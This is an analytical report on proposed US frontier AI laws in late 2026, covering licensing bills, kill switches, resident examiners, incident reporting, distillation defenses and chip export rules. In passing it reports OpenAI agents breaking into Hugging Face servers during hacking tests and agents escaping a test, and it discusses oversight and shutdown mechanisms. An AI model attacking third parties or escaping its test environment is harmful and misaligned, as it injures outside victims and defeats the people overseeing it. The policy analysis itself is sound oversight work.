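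The bill also sets a lower revenue threshold than California's law, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million a year. It would require a framework and an audit from a company that earned $50 million over three years, if it spent enough on AI.

The wording on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) also poses a risk to small companies. The computing total includes the original training run, so a start-up that makes small changes to a downloaded frontier model could arguably count as a frontier developer, even if its own work used very little computing power. It would then have to publish a transparency report on a model it did not build. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing power a company itself uses.

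A shortage of auditors could also favor the largest developers. The five or so companies in the top tier could hire most of the few qualified auditors, leaving a new competitor unable to find one within its 90-day deadline. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough licensed verifiers. It does not extend the deadline for a company that cannot find an auditor.

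## Bills that would let the government block a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent danger. Two proposals from the first week of December 2026 would require a model to be examined before it goes into use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval for a release and leave the testing to outside verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model.

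OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before policymakers in Washington began to worry more about overregulation. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal evaluation program for advanced AI. Their bill would have required officials to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it also would have required the program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

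### From a finished model to a decision

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a larger AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had released their draft a day earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that both proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and that neither would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
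|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What triggers the review | Release | Internal use or release |
| Who decides | The regulator must approve the release | The Commerce Secretary can block the model |
| Sponsors | One Democratic senator | Two House Democrats and one House Republican |

Suppose that Larkspur, the imaginary developer from the FRONTIER Act example, finishes a new model that both bills cover. Under the MONITOR Act, Larkspur would have to seek approval before offering the model to customers. A verification organization would evaluate the model, and the government would then approve or refuse the release. If the government refused, Larkspur would break the law by releasing the model anyway. It could probably challenge the refusal in federal court, because the Administrative Procedure Act of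 1946 generally lets companies contest final agency decisions. The judge would not retest the model, but would consider whether the agency had reasonable grounds for its decision.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be working at Larkspur when it finished training a model. They would test the model before Larkspur's staff began using it, and again before customers did. If the model fell short of the federal standards, Larkspur would have to improve it. The Secretary could block the model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous, and could issue an emergency order to stop it if it became a serious and immediate danger once in use. The sponsors promise "due process" for developers and civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

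The two bills differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the one that requires a license, a model stays off the market while its application is unanswered. Under the other, the Secretary has to act to stop a release, so an overworked or reluctant official may let a dangerous model through. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in the OpenAI proposal it reviewed in June. That plan required CAISI to evaluate a model before release but gave it no power to block the release, and the developer could release the model if the evaluation missed a deadline, so the requirement would have depended on CAISI having enough staff. The SAFE AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring the test before anyone uses the model.

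The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a license for releases would not. An evaluator stationed at OpenAI might have noticed in May that the hacking tests were going wrong. But OpenAI might have argued that the Act did not apply because a model undergoing a hacking test was not yet in internal use. The final text should specify whether testing counts as internal use.

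Approval before release matters most for models that people can download. The government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but emergency powers used after release cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have already copied.

Schiff seems to have considered both ways of organizing the tests. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. His bill relies on outside organizations instead. This means the government doesn't have to hire all the testers, but it depends on a small market of auditors with very few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than an industry of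 private assessors built from scratch.

### Paying for what a model does

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Hugging Face break-in is an example, since OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone and Hugging Face was not its customer. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which can be difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers and there is no agreed standard of reasonable care for AI agents.

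The bill's effect depends on whether victims must still prove that the developer was careless. If they don't have to, a developer would owe damages even if it had followed every federal standard, which would give it a reason to fix dangers the standards missed. If victims must prove carelessness, government approval could become the developer's best defense, because a jury may find it hard to call a company careless when federal evaluators tested and approved its model.

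Liability works best when a company can afford to compensate those it harms. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face for 41 compromised servers, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, any further increase in the danger doesn't change how much the company could lose. Lawsuits therefore cannot replace the power to block a model, although the Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms as an important backstop to a developer's other duties.

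### Limits on the pace of development

The most unusual power in the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI regulate models before they are built. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they call the bill the first to deal directly with the pace of development and recursive self-improvement.

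The idea became prominent in July, when employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people have signed it, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when to use those tools. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting a US agency impose limits without waiting for an agreement with other countries.

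A limit on inputs is the easier kind to check, because officials can count chips and electricity, but it is also easier to get around. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training computation each year, and its researchers found methods that got twice as much from each operation. The next model would be as capable as one trained the old way with four times the computation. Automated research could greatly speed up the search for better methods, so a limit on computing power alone would be least effective in the situation that most worries the signatories.

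A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but requires measuring them reliably, and a model can fail a test of something it is able to do. CAISI would also have to decide how to respond if a company kept to its training plan but the model turned out more capable than expected. Under the quoted wording, the companies specify the bounds, which raises the question of whether CAISI could reject one that was too loose.

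Human oversight would also need a definition. CAISI might require a person to approve every major training run and every change to a model's goals, but an engineer could comply by approving hundreds of changes an hour without understanding any of them.

Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are cautious about the signatories' claims. They find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much such automation would accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They still favor some preparation. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, recommends, among other steps, using the government's talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

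The main objection to the United States acting alone is that Chinese companies might overtake American ones. Leading Chinese models are only months behind in hacking ability, and a limit could delay American developers by a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who describe their proposals as tentative, reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, and a Chinese company with good methods of its own would keep advancing.

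Congress could start by collecting the evidence it would need to set any limit. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Under the bill, CAISI would track how well models do AI research on their own, and evaluations before release would have to test for this ability. Federal evaluators could also ask companies that have testing agreements with the government how much of their AI development takes place without human review. The bill would not limit development, and a company could avoid the questions by not signing a testing agreement, since the agreements are voluntary.

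Company leaders who support legislation may not support a strong law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A month earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

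### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, those provisions would begin around September 1, 2028, more than a year after the earliest dates people in AI policy have discussed for recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

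AI can change a great deal in 18 months. OpenAI took about five months to go from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which always did. A standard written at the start of the 18 months could be out of date before it applied to anyone.

Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would have to hire evaluators, get them security clearances and write standards that could survive a lawsuit. But Congress could stagger the deadlines so that evaluators began work at the companies before the standards were finished. They would not need a final rule to notice that agents had escaped from a test. Until evaluators arrived, the Secretary would have to rely on the companies, whistleblowers and CAISI's voluntary tests to learn of an emergency.

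### The Senate draft and the kill switch

In September three senators were negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan, who relayed a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks. The government could have blocked certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged a block in federal court.

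A duty of care sets a goal and lets the developer choose the method, so it does not go out of date when testing improves. But a developer may not learn whether it has done enough until a regulator or judge decides. The draft might also have covered less than the House bills, since Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which would not include a break-in by an AI agent.

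Gold reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce a bill within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in December, and the senators' draft was not among them. Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Commerce Committee, has her own framework. It rests on six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026) and includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

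The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm.

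Requiring a shutdown switch would settle in advance whether a system can technically be shut down. If hospitals or utilities relied on the system, an order to slow it down could do less damage than a complete halt. But a switch is useful only if someone recognizes the danger and is willing to act, and in June OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue although they could have stopped them. Congress would also have to reconcile the bill with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which lets only the Commerce Secretary issue such orders.

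### Examiners modeled on nuclear plants and banks

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November, borrows its methods from older dangerous industries. It has three parts:

- **A hazard scale.** Standards, defense, intelligence and health agencies, with the national laboratories, would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.
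- **Resident examiners.** Federal teams would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would deal only with national security, leaving content moderation and business decisions alone.
- **Stricter rules for military AI.** Models for high-risk missions would need independent testing. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face penalties if they knowingly hid dangers or recklessly ignored warnings.

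Nuclear regulation offers a good precedent for the examiners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating power plant and moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. AI companies could reasonably face the same arrangement. The hazard scale is harder to copy. The Energy Department can sort a nuclear facility largely by the type and amount of radioactive material it holds, because physicists know what that material can do. Nobody can judge a model's danger from its size or training computation in the same way. A reactor also changes little over decades, while a developer may replace its best model every few months.

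Biosafety levels are a closer match, since they depend on judgment. Experts consider what the laboratory plans to do with a microbe, how easily it spreads, how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Officials could assess a model similarly, by asking what it can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work. But the government's biosafety manual is advisory. Binding rules apply to a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and listing a microbe is easier than describing an ability that no model has yet shown. A model's abilities can also grow after the assessment, when someone gives it better tools or more computing power.

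Resident examiners can fail even when they find serious problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal powers, extensive access and numerical measures, such as capital ratios, that AI examiners lack. An AI examiner who finds a serious problem therefore needs a deadline for the company to fix it and a clear way to refer it to an official who can stop the model.

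The comparisons support putting independent people inside the companies, but they help much less with deciding which models are too dangerous to use. The framework's claim that "nothing else works" without a common scale is overstated. Before anyone agrees on hazard levels, examiners can check whether a company protects its model from theft or shuts down a failed test.

### Arguments over government approval

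Critics doubt that the government can judge systems that their own makers do not fully understand. CAISI's appropriation is only $15 million. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

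The government also has expertise that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical defense among the capabilities it says no private company can replicate. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test hacking ability well, and companies are no better than governments at testing whether a model will stay under control. Where government evaluators lack expertise, funding them before giving them a veto is a better response than leaving every decision to the developers.

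Officials could use the power to approve models to punish a company for criticism or to help a competitor. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic fear, and the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will. Rep. Jacobs' office promises due process, and the unsigned framework would limit examiners to national security. Supporters can also point out that the White House already influences releases informally.

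A license would improve on that if officials had to apply public criteria, give written reasons and meet a deadline. But a company waiting to launch a product may give in to an improper demand even if it would eventually win in court. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the decision to a bipartisan commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That protection has limits, since President Trump fired a Democratic member of that commission in June 2025.

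Delaying a model's release can lead to deaths if the model would have helped researchers find a drug or defenders repair a power company's software. Officials may underestimate this harm because the public blames them for disasters they allowed but rarely notices benefits they delayed. In a cautionary example from nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity were also responsible.

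Maloy says the SAFE AI Act would give companies "clear rules", while Beyer presents safety as the way to "an age of responsible AI innovation". The UK institute spent four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that testing need not take long. A firm deadline would keep delays short, but Congress would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Allowing release at that point would remove the regulator's power to block the model, while requiring the developer to keep waiting would leave it exposed to the long delays the deadline was meant to prevent. A sensible compromise would be one short extension that requires officials to name the specific danger they are still investigating.

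State laws could add to the delay, because a federally approved model might still break a stricter state rule. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework must override state laws. Jacobs disagrees and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to regulating individual models because companies now build AI systems that combine several models with other software and hardware. An approved model could become more dangerous when a developer connects it to new tools or runs many copies as a team. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than an organization that tested the model once. A license could require a new review after major changes, but each review would add to the delay.

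The Foundation for American Innovation warns against writing detailed technical standards into law. The SAFE AI Act partly addresses this objection by leaving the standards to officials, who can revise them without a vote in Congress.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with formal support from both parties, since Jay Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. But it has only one Republican sponsor and would give federal officials more control over AI development than either of the others.

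## Duties to prevent foreign copying and criminal misuse

The government can block a model only while its developer controls it. A foreign company that steals a model, or trains a close imitation, can release it without US approval, and a criminal may need only a customer account to misuse one. Federal officials and members of Congress therefore want developers, chip sellers and data centers to guard against copying and misuse. The broadest measure in force is a Commerce Department rule of November 19, 2026, on supplying computing power to Chinese companies. Two bills from the summer would let developers warn one another about attacks and require them to report their models' dangerous abilities.

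| Danger | Who would act | Federal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Developers | FRONTIER Act (proposed): a published plan for protecting the weights |
| Distillation by foreign companies | Developers | Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (proposed): freedom to share warnings |
| Remote use of restricted chips | Chip exporters and data centers | November chip rule (in force): a license |
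| Attacks by customers | Developers | White House limits on who may use the newest models (informal) |

### Stealing a model and imitating it

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and can train away its safeguards. Stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, so newer proposals focus on prevention. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to cover the cybersecurity of its weights, according to Representative Trahan's office. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some weights under export control, but the government never enforced it. The November chip rule removed the export control category for those weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

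Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, leaves the weights where they are. It usually goes like this:

1. The copier opens many accounts with the developer of a stronger model.
2. It sends the model questions that cover the skills it wants, sometimes millions of them.
3. It saves the answers, along with any of the model's reasoning that it can get.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

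By using the stronger model's answers, the copier can skip much of the expensive trial and error that produced them. But it still needs a decent model of its own to start from and chips to train it on.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to distill American models. It also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. American developers forbid it in their terms of service, but they would struggle to enforce a contract against a company in China that used false names.

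Developers rely mostly on technical defenses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped copiers extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also began charging for some suspicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. The company reported that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

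Anthropic put the false-positive rate of its detection system below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, screening two million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 2,000. The company acknowledged that it was losing revenue and might disrupt legitimate work. It asked other American developers to adopt similar defenses, because copiers can move to whichever good model is easiest to copy.

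### Letting competitors share warnings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about distillation in April, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). Antitrust law limits this cooperation. A court may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers as a boycott, and an agreement to hold back products as a cartel. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, points out that existing guidance does not clearly protect the sharing of information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Evidence of distillation can include both kinds of information because it comes from customers' accounts.

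Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation from antitrust claims:

- **Sharing information or help.** Companies could exchange warnings, data, software or staff to deal with a covered risk. These risks include theft, distillation by China and certain other countries, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and dangerous self-improvement.
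- **Agreeing to hold back.** Companies could jointly delay or limit the training, release or use of a model. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit, but they would not need approval.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, notices 20,000 accounts sending similar questions and gives a competitor the accounts' network addresses. The bill would protect this exchange if both companies used the information only for security and had internal controls to keep it from other staff, such as the sales team. It would not protect them if they also used the exchange to agree on prices.

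The protection is an affirmative defense, so the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for security alone, though an "insubstantial" commercial purpose would not disqualify them. The attorney general could still seek an injunction against an agreement that violated antitrust law, and could win by showing either that the companies had failed to prove their defense or that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall. A joint delay might be blocked on the second ground if it left a less careful developer with the most capable model.

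The provision on joint delays is the riskier one for competition. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to information sharing, so the rule about purpose would have to prevent abuse of joint delays. Motives can be hard to separate when a delay reduces a real danger and also gives the slower company time to catch up. Cautious lawyers might still advise clients against such an agreement, because the defense would be tested only after someone sued.

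Schiff's bill also has a privacy gap. His office compares it to a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which requires companies to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The bill has no such requirement, although a record of someone's questions to an AI model can be very personal.

Just Security, a publication on national security law, supports the bill partly because competition leaves developers less time to build safeguards. The bill also has unusually broad political backing. Its House cosponsors include Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists Google, the America First Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the bill's supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list. The bill permits cooperation but does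 not require it, so a developer could still keep a serious attack secret.

### Reporting a dangerous ability

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on June 25, would require developers to report certain dangers to the Commerce Department within seven days. These include dangerous model capabilities that nobody has used yet. The FRONTIER Act also requires incident reports, but generally only after something has gone wrong.

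The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would then require reports of:

- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt that had a credible chance of success
- abilities that could seriously help someone attack important software or infrastructure
- abilities that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
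- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could endanger the country
- attempts by a model to escape human control
- near misses that ended well only through luck or someone else's actions

OpenAI would probably have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after the British tests of its hacking ability. If a report described an imminent or continuing danger, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million per violation per day, and Commerce could demand documents and testimony to enforce the law.

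The bill addresses developers' fear that a candid report will be used against them. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against the developer, and governments generally could not use its contents to regulate or punish the developer. Agencies could still act on the information to prevent harm, and victims could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. These protections should encourage early reporting, but the exception for preventing harm is broad and could lead to litigation over whether an order prevents harm or regulates the company.

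Surprisingly, nothing on the list clearly covers distillation campaigns. The item on theft of weights does not apply, because a distillation campaign collects a model's answers without taking its weights. Commerce could add distillation by regulation, but it would be simpler for Congress to put it in the bill.

Moran thought a separate reporting bill might move faster than the large June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill has made little progress, with one sponsor and a referral to House Energy and Commerce.

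### The November rule on chips

For years, Chinese companies could rent access overseas to chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. From November 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company.

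The new rule closes most of this gap by regulating the chips that go into the data center. An exporter, or anyone who later transfers the chips abroad, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application individually.

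"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data center with 758 H200s would cross the threshold.

A cluster of 758 H200s is small by frontier standards. Training a model with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, it would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in California law. The chip threshold therefore also covers customers that rent chips mainly to run models or to train small ones.

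For example, a Malaysian company with 5,000 H200s might have been renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer before the rule appeared. Those 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 31.7 million, well above the threshold.

- **Keeping the customer.** The data center has until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Without one, it must cut the service to 757 chips or fewer, or "face future export restrictions", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).
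- **Buying more chips for that customer.** Its supplier needs a license because of the Chinese customer. It also needs one because the chips are going to Malaysia, one of five countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion. The others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
- **Taking on another Chinese customer.** The data center may need a license even if it had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips.
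- **Serving an online store.** It needs no data center license if the Chinese customer uses the chips only to recommend products.

American companies can send chips to their own data centers in the five countries without the country-based license if the exporter files the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The companies still need a license to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy.

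The rule counts chips together when their data centers work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two linked buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be much better suited to running a finished model than to training a large one, because chips that train a model together need fast connections between them.

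Front companies are a bigger problem. The rule requires exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers. A careful operator should detect a simple front, but may miss a Chinese company that hides behind a local firm with convincing documents.

US policy on chips is also somewhat inconsistent. Under a January 2026 rule, sales to China of chips such as the H200 get individual review instead of near-automatic refusal if they meet strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Commerce Department could therefore approve a sale to China while refusing a license for a similar cluster in Malaysia. A defender of the policy could reply that officials review both transactions and can attach conditions to them.

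AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule appeared. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. If so, Chinese developers can keep training models at home, and stopping smuggling matters at least as much as regulating rentals.

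### Chip controls in the defense bill

Commerce issued the chip rule without a new law, and a later administration could withdraw it the same way. The House had already passed a bill on the same subject, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. That margin suggests Congress could write the control into law if the Senate and the president agreed.

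The annual defense authorization bill is the most likely route for new restrictions this year. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering adding stricter chip controls to it and wanted Trump's approval first. The Senate's version already has a section on Chinese AI models. Zhou explains that it would stop the Pentagon from buying or using models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, including models that others had distilled from them. This would protect the military's own systems but would not limit what Chinese developers can buy or copy.

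### Checking customers

Schiff's and Moran's bills would not require a developer to identify its customers. Federal identity checks have instead focused on users of computing power. Under the January rule, a company selling chips to China must give the Commerce Department a list of certain remote users, including those in Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but it left office without finishing the rule.

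The White House has restricted access to the models themselves case by case, as it did with GPT-5.6 in June. This gives defenders a head start on criminals, but it favors well-known organizations. An independent security researcher may be as skilled as a bank's security team but has no employer to vouch for them and no contact at the White House.

Restrictions based on nationality are worse for research. When Commerce barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, American researchers lost access too. Defenses against copying can also hinder research. People who study a model's behavior often write the earlier part of a conversation themselves to see how the model reacts to a particular situation, and Anthropic's ban on editing conversations would make this harder unless they could get an exemption.

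An identity check would burden researchers less than individual government approval. A developer could let anyone ask how a software flaw works and require a verified identity only from people who want help writing a working attack. This would deter many ordinary criminals. It would also make distillation more expensive, because someone using thousands of accounts to copy a model would need thousands of identities. The check would do little against a foreign intelligence service that can supply false identities.

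Screening also works only for a limited time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that downloadable models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. On that estimate, a criminal whom a developer turns away could download a similarly capable model about half a year later. That delay is still useful if defenders get the closed model first and use the time to repair their software.

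### Would duties at home help China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that duties on American developers will give the lead to Chinese companies, which would not be bound by those duties. This argument matters because the lead is short. On December 3, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

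Raschka's figure covers general ability, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI's covers only hacking. Epoch AI also published its estimate in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Both figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison between China and the United States. They also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the lead inside the laboratories is probably longer.

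A 30-day government review would use about a third of a three-month lead, but it would delay sales much more than research. The developer could keep using the model internally and training its successor, and a Chinese company could not distill the model without access to it. An annual audit or an incident report should cause even less delay.

The argument is stronger against limits on development itself, such as those the SAFE AI Act would allow, because a year's delay would be longer than either estimate of the gap.

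Duties to prevent copying can protect the US lead, and some evidence suggests that blocking distillation already does. China's Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at stopping distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new US chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

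Suppose each new Moonshot model arrives three months behind the best American one, and American models improve at a steady pace. Just before its next launch, Moonshot would be nine months behind if it releases a model every six months, and 15 months behind if it releases one every 12 months.

These reports come from unnamed people, and the forecast about Moonshot depends on a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause because it includes licenses and a threshold. Chinese companies are also adapting. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times as large. Better designs reduce the need for American chips, and a ban on distillation would not stop companies from developing them.

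The chip rule may also help American developers more directly, because computing power that Chinese companies can no longer rent is available to their competitors. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. It also reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though other things affect that price.

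## The Sanders bill for a 50 percent public stake

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, introduced a bill that would transfer half of every large AI company to the public without paying the owners. A federal fund would hold and vote the shares and finance public services and payments to citizens. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion.

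### Which companies would give up shares

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four kinds of business count:

- **AI services.** This means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act.
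- **AI data centers.** These are sites that train or run models at scale. A site with more than 20 megawatts of power also counts if it has liquid cooling or very dense racks of equipment, even if it does no AI work.
- **Computing equipment.** The bill covers chips, computers, networking gear and storage for AI data centers or large models.
- **Advanced robotics.** These machines use AI to work at least partly without human control, and would probably include driverless cars.

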